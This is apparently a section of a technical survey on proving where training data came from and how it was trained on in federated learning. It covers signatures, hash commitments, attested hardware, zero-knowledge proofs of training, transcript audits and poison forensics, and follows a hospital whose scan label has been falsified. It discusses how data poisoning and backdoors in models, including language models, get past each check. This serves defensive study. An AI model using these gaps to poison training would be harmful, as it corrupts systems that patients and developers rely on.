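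## Signed data, attested hardware and proofs of training

A server can check a model's completion sent by a worker by regenerating it and comparing the two. It cannot check human judgements this way, so for data that people produce it has to rely on evidence of where the data came from and what happened to it afterwards.

Suppose ten hospitals are training a model together to find tumours in lung scans. An attacker steals a radiologist's password, logs in, and labels a scan that shows a tumour as "clear". The hospital then trains on this record exactly as instructed. The server might want evidence for six separate claims about it:

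| Claim | Usual evidence | Result for the false label |
|---|---|---|
| The named person sent it | digital signature | right account, wrong person |
| Nobody has changed it since | signature or hash | true |
| The hospital committed to it before training | published hash | true |
| The hospital computed its update from it | proof of training, or checks of a training transcript | true |
| It came from the stated device | attested hardware | false if the attacker used another computer, true if they took over the radiologist's |
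| Its content is true | none of these | false |

### Signatures and hash commitments

A digital signature uses a secret key, which the radiologist's account holds, and a matching public key, which the hospital publishes. When the radiologist saves a label, the software combines the secret key with the record to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, and the check fails if even one pixel of the scan has changed.

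In practice the software signs a hash of the record. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the secret key signed the record. The attacker had that access, so the false label has a valid signature. The radiologist could also have signed a false label on purpose. Farhadkhani and colleagues, who recommend training only on signed data, concede that such data may still be strategic, and they expect most social media data to be strategic.

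A hash can also serve as a commitment. If the hospital publishes the hash of its dataset before training, it cannot later swap records without someone noticing. Hashing the whole dataset at once makes it awkward to prove anything about a single scan, so systems often use a Merkle tree. The software hashes every record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. To prove that a scan is among a million committed records, the hospital shows the scan and 20 other hashes, which total 640 bytes. The verifier recomputes the path up to the root without seeing the other records.

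A plain hash can leak private information. If a record consists of a known patient's name and one of 50 diagnoses, anyone can hash all 50 versions and see which one matches. Adding a long secret random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

The strongest attacks that Bouaziz and colleagues built from poisoned pictures depended on choosing new poison at every step, in response to the current model. A hospital that has committed to its data can't do that. If hospitals add new scans every week, an attacker partly regains this ability, because each new commitment is another chance to respond to the model. Commitment doesn't stop the false label, because the attacker chose it before training and has no need to change it.

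*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes a protocol in which a data owner, such as a bank, publishes a commitment to the records it has authorised. The trainer publishes a commitment to its training set and submits a proof after training. An auditor can then check that the trainer computed each step correctly and measure how far the two sets of records overlap, without seeing any features or labels. The protocol covers linear and logistic regression. It could expose a hospital that padded its dataset with records from elsewhere, but it would not detect a false label in a record the hospital itself had authorised.

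### Attested hardware

Many processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents are out of reach of the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running there:

1. The processor hashes the program as it loads it into the protected area.
2. It signs this hash with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
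3. The remote party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.

If the hospital accepts labels only from attested software on registered workstations, the attacker can't use a stolen password to submit them from a laptop at home. This is the only one of the first five claims that might expose the false label. It won't if the attacker controls the radiologist's workstation through remote-access software, because the label then comes from the genuine program on a registered machine.

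Attested hardware could also show that a hospital trained as instructed, but large models don't fit in the protected memory. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, a system that trains at full speed on ordinary hardware and checks samples afterwards. It divides training into blocks, for example four layers of the model over three training steps. The company doing the training stores the values at the edges of each block and sends the customer their hashes. Later the customer picks some blocks, and a protected processor recomputes them from the stored values and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

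The chance that such spot checks detect falsification depends on how much the trainer falsified. If it falsified a tenth of the blocks, 44 random checks would find at least one of them 99% of the time. If it falsified one block in 1,000, the same checks would find one about 4% of the time.

Jin and colleagues designed AFTune for a customer who supplies the data and distrusts the cloud company that trains on them. In the hospital's case, by contrast, the party that supplies the data may be the corrupted one. AFTune could confirm that the hospital used the agreed data and settings, but it does not check whether those data are poisoned.

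### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A hospital could use one to prove, without showing the server any scans, that it started from the server's model, ran the agreed training steps on the dataset it had committed to, and obtained exactly the update it submitted.

Such proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation at random points can be much easier than repeating it. Suppose a worker claims that multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers gives a third. Repeating the work in the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. The verifier can instead choose 1,000 random numbers, multiply the second table by them, multiply the first table by the result, and compare this with the claimed table multiplied by the same random numbers. That takes three million multiplications,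 and if even one entry in the claimed table is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proofs of training use more elaborate checks of this kind for multiplications, lookup tables for functions that are not simple arithmetic, and commitments that keep the numbers hidden.

Proofs of training take little computation to check but a lot to produce. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early systems handled only simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, and that some proved only a random sample of the training steps. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, extended proofs to networks with 10 million parameters by combining the proofs for different layers and steps.

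*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system in which the trainer folds the proof for each step into the proof for all earlier steps. The server then checks one small proof, which takes no longer after 10,000 steps than after ten. On an image classifier with 10 million parameters, Kaizen took 22 minutes per step in an early version of the paper, and about 15 in a later comparison.

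For language models, the main way to reduce the work of proving training is to prove only the training of a LoRA adapter or something similar. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for models with up to 13 billion parameters, one training example at a time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also restricts training to a small set of parameters, and ties its proofs to records of the data's origin and rules about the data's use.

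*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a finished model's test performance instead of its training. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model does on them. This order stops the trainer from tuning the model to the test texts. The proof gives no evidence about the training data, and a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor happened to choose a text containing the trigger.

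| System | What the trainer proves | Parameters in the model | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | training steps | 10 million | under 1 second per step | not compared here |
| Kaizen | all steps so far | 10 million | about 15 minutes per step | 0.13 seconds |
| zkLoRA | one step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 5 to 13 minutes, including commitments | 2 to 4 seconds |
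| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | steps of 2,048 tokens | not compared here | 17 to 31 seconds per step | 0.13 seconds per 10,000 steps |
| zkLLMPoT | one test result | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds in total, plus commitments | under 0.5 seconds |

These systems ran on different models and machines, so the table's figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that long training runs would take discouragingly long to prove. Kaizen used 16 images per step, so a single pass over 50,000 images would take 3,125 steps and about 32 days of proving. In the study of harmful instruction data by Ye and colleagues, each worker held 500 examples. At zkLoRA's rates, proving one pass over a single worker's examples would take 1.6 to 4.6 days, depending on the model.

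*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites an estimate that current proof methods would multiply the cost of training a leading model by about 500,000. It also notes that existing systems convert the model's numbers to a form with exact arithmetic, while graphics chips round at every operation, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

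The paper proposes that the trainer publish hashes of the data, the starting parameters and the model's design before training, publish more hashes during training, and then prove only the steps an auditor picks. It estimates that this would add 2% to 10% to the trainer's costs and that a working prototype is about three years away. An independent device would also record the traffic between the trainer's machines, because a trainer could otherwise publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place. None of this exists yet, and the paper lists 13 open problems.

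### What a proof leaves the attacker

Even a perfect proof of training would accept the false label, because it verifies only that the hospital committed to the record, trained on it and sent the resulting update, all of which is true. More generally, Boudou and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs can show that a worker's data lie within an agreed range and that its updates match the dataset it committed to. This rules out arbitrary messages but does not guard against data poisoning, so they conclude that a system with such proofs still needs a robust learning method.

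How much the server gains depends on how much more harm fabricated messages do than false data. The difference is sometimes enormous. In tests by Bouaziz and colleagues with the Adam method, a small share of fabricated gradients ruined a model that the same share of poisoned pictures barely harmed. A proof of training would have prevented this, but a robust rule that needs much less computation might have too. Against the strongest attacks, the error floor has the same order for false data as for arbitrary messages. A hospital federation that already limits outliers would therefore spend days computing proofs mainly to narrow the attacker's options.

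Proving that the data lie within a range, as in the thermometer example, takes little work and may be more useful than that suggests. A range check does not help with the scan, because "clear" and "tumour" are both permitted labels.

### Checks of a training transcript

A trainer willing to show its data to a trusted auditor can use methods that need less computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the trainer give the auditor a transcript containing its data, its code and the copies of the model saved during training. The auditor then tests whether this transcript could have produced the finished model.

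The trainer must derive its random numbers from the data. It hashes every record, combines the hashes with a short number of its own choice, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the records. Changing one bit of one record therefore changes both, so a dishonest trainer can't design records to have a particular effect at a particular point in training, or search for an innocent dataset that produces the same model.

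The auditor next tests how well each saved copy of the model fits about 1% of the records that the trainer claims to have used just before saving it. A model fits records it has just seen better than records it has not seen. If the trainer made up the copy or secretly left out much of the data, the usual jump in fit is missing or too small. Where something looks wrong, the auditor repeats that stretch of training and compares the results.

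The tests on a sample of records add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any repeated stretches. Choi and colleagues tried them on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, with training divided into 18 stretches. In one experiment, the trainer secretly added text to a single stretch, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% more in the form of computer code. The tests of fit found nothing because the auditor didn't have the hidden text. But the model's parameters had moved unusually far during that stretch, and repeating it exposed the addition.

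The method would miss a modest amount of data hidden in a few stretches, and Choi and colleagues say it cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, a far smaller share of the text than the 5% in this test. The method also has not been proven to withstand new attacks, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data during training.

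The false label is even easier for the attacker, because it is openly included in the declared dataset, in its proper place in the order, and the model fits it as well as any other record. An auditor with the transcript could open the scan and look at it, which the federated server can't do, but checking that the training took place doesn't include reading scans.

### Checking the signals between layers

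When a model is too large for one volunteer's machine, a training system can give each worker a few of the model's layers. Each worker passes its layers' output to the next worker, and gradients come back along the same route. The server can't apply a median or a trimmed mean to these signals as it would to gradients for the whole model, because they come from different layers and different examples.

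*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted machines between the groups of workers. Each machine keeps a running average of the signals that pass through it and flags any that differ too much from the average, by several measures of distance. The system bans workers that are flagged repeatedly. It learns what is normal during an initial period with only honest workers, and it assumes that corrupted workers are a minority in every group.

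In the main tests, 128 workers trained a language model with 600 million parameters, and a quarter of the workers were corrupted. When the corrupted workers replaced their layers' output with zeros, the model's final loss on held-out text was 11.8 without the checks. With the checks it was 3.8, the same as without an attack. The checks missed all the workers that reversed the sign of the corrections, but that attack raised the loss only to about 3.9. With a model of 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, 95% of the workers that the system banned were corrupted, but it found only 69% of the corrupted workers. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

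All of this concerns the computation. Dolatabadi and colleagues assume that honest workers run the first and last layers, since those layers handle the users' data and compute the loss. The false label would enter through these trusted workers, and the signals between the other layers would look ordinary because they are the model's response to the scan.

### Tracing an error back to its source

Provenance is more useful once somebody has noticed an error. If a model calls a patient's scan clear and a biopsy later finds a tumour, for example, the method in *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) can be used to look for the training records responsible. It groups the records by their effect on the model's parameters, then makes the model approximately forget one group at a time. If the error remains just as strong without a group, that group is probably not the cause, and the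 method sets it aside. It then divides the remaining records again and repeats the process until only suspicious ones are left.

In tests on six kinds of poisoning, covering images and malware detection, the method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records, and at least 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned. At those rates, if 1,000 records were poisoned, it would find 968 of them and wrongly flag about 16 clean ones. This is much better than detectors usually manage before an attack succeeds, because the investigator already has an input on which the model fails.

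If the records are signed, the hospital can trace the suspicious labels to the account that signed them. It would find that the same radiologist's account had signed most of them, suspend that account, and have someone read every other scan labelled from it. The signature identifies only the account the attacker used, so the hospital should not treat it alone as proof of the radiologist's guilt.

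The method needs the training data, which a federated server doesn't have. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to federated learning. The server keeps copies of the model and the workers' updates, and uses them to estimate how far each worker pushed the model towards the wrong answer. An honest hospital with mostly healthy patients also pushes the model towards "clear", so the method compares each worker's influence on the wrongly classified scan with its influence on a scan that really is clear. Jia and colleagues proved that this separates honest from corrupted workers under their definition of an attack, and tested it on five datasets. At best, the method identifies the hospital, which then has to find the account itself.

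Storing every worker's updates adds to the privacy risk, and secure aggregation would make it impossible.

### Data that the coordinator assigns

When the training data are public, the coordinator can choose them, so a worker has no dataset of its own to corrupt. INTELLECT-2 did this with its prompts. For pretraining, *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Gauntlet. The Templar project used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model on the machines of anonymous participants, whom it paid according to their contributions.

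Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of text. A validator applies the participant's update to a copy of the model and measures the loss before and after. A useful update should lower the loss, and more so on the assigned text than on other text. If the loss doesn't fall more on the assigned text, the participant probably copied someone else's update or trained on something different. A running rating combines the results over many rounds and determines the participant's pay and its influence on the model.

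This checks the claim about computation indirectly, with a tiny fraction of the computation a cryptographic proof requires. It is also easier to pass. A worker could train on all of its assigned text plus 250 poisoned documents, and the update would still lower the loss on the assigned text. Assigning data rules out false records only if the coordinator can also tell that the worker used nothing else, and repeating a random sample of the work would help with this. Assigning data also makes the coordinator responsible for the quality of the text, including any poison that was on the web when the coordinator collected it.

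Hospitals can't use this approach for their own scans. They joined the federation precisely because the coordinator doesn't have the data.

### Official guidance, and evidence about content

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI, with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, published *AI Data Security*, guidance for organisations that train or run AI systems. It advises them to obtain data from reliable sources and record the data's provenance, to verify hashes when they store or move data, to sign every authorised revision, and to process data in trusted computing environments.

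Hashes directly counter one attack that the guidance discusses. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and put something else there. If the list includes a hash of each original item, anyone who downloads the altered version can tell that it has changed. This attack depends on the second claim in the table above being false, but the attack on the hospital doesn't, so hashes can't stop it.

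Besides provenance, the guidance recommends searching for anomalous records before training and removing them. For the scans, the best evidence of whether a label is correct would come from outside the record, such as a biopsy, a later scan, or a second radiologist with a separate account. If the hospital has a second radiologist read a random 2% of its scans and the attacker has falsified 250 labels, the chance that none of the 250 is in the sample is about 0.6%. If the attacker has falsified only ten, the chance that the sample misses them all is 82%. As with trusted reference data, somebody has to pay for examples known to be right, but the hospital can do this without showing a scan to anyone outside.

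### Costs to privacy and to contributors without certified devices

Signatures that reveal which radiologist labelled which scan also create a record of each employee's work and mistakes. The hospital can limit who sees this record by keeping the staff signatures private and signing the commitment to the whole dataset in its own name. The server's operator can then trace data to the hospital, which can trace it to the employee who labelled it. Volunteers have no institution to sign for them, so they must either give up anonymity or use a pseudonym. Pseudonymous signatures offer little protection against an attacker who can create a thousand pseudonyms.

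Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that attested hardware depends on chips controlled by a handful of companies, which everyone who relies on attestation has to trust. They expect new chips designed for verification to take six to ten years. Jin and colleagues note that protected areas are common on ordinary processors but inconsistently supported on the graphics chips and other accelerators used for training.

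A federation that accepts updates only from certified machines excludes honest workers who lack them. Among hospitals, these are likely to be the smaller and poorer ones, whose patients may have diseases that the others rarely see. Excluding them would do the same damage as a trimmed mean that discards updates from the only worker with pictures of the digit 7, except that the hospitals' data would be missing from the start of training.
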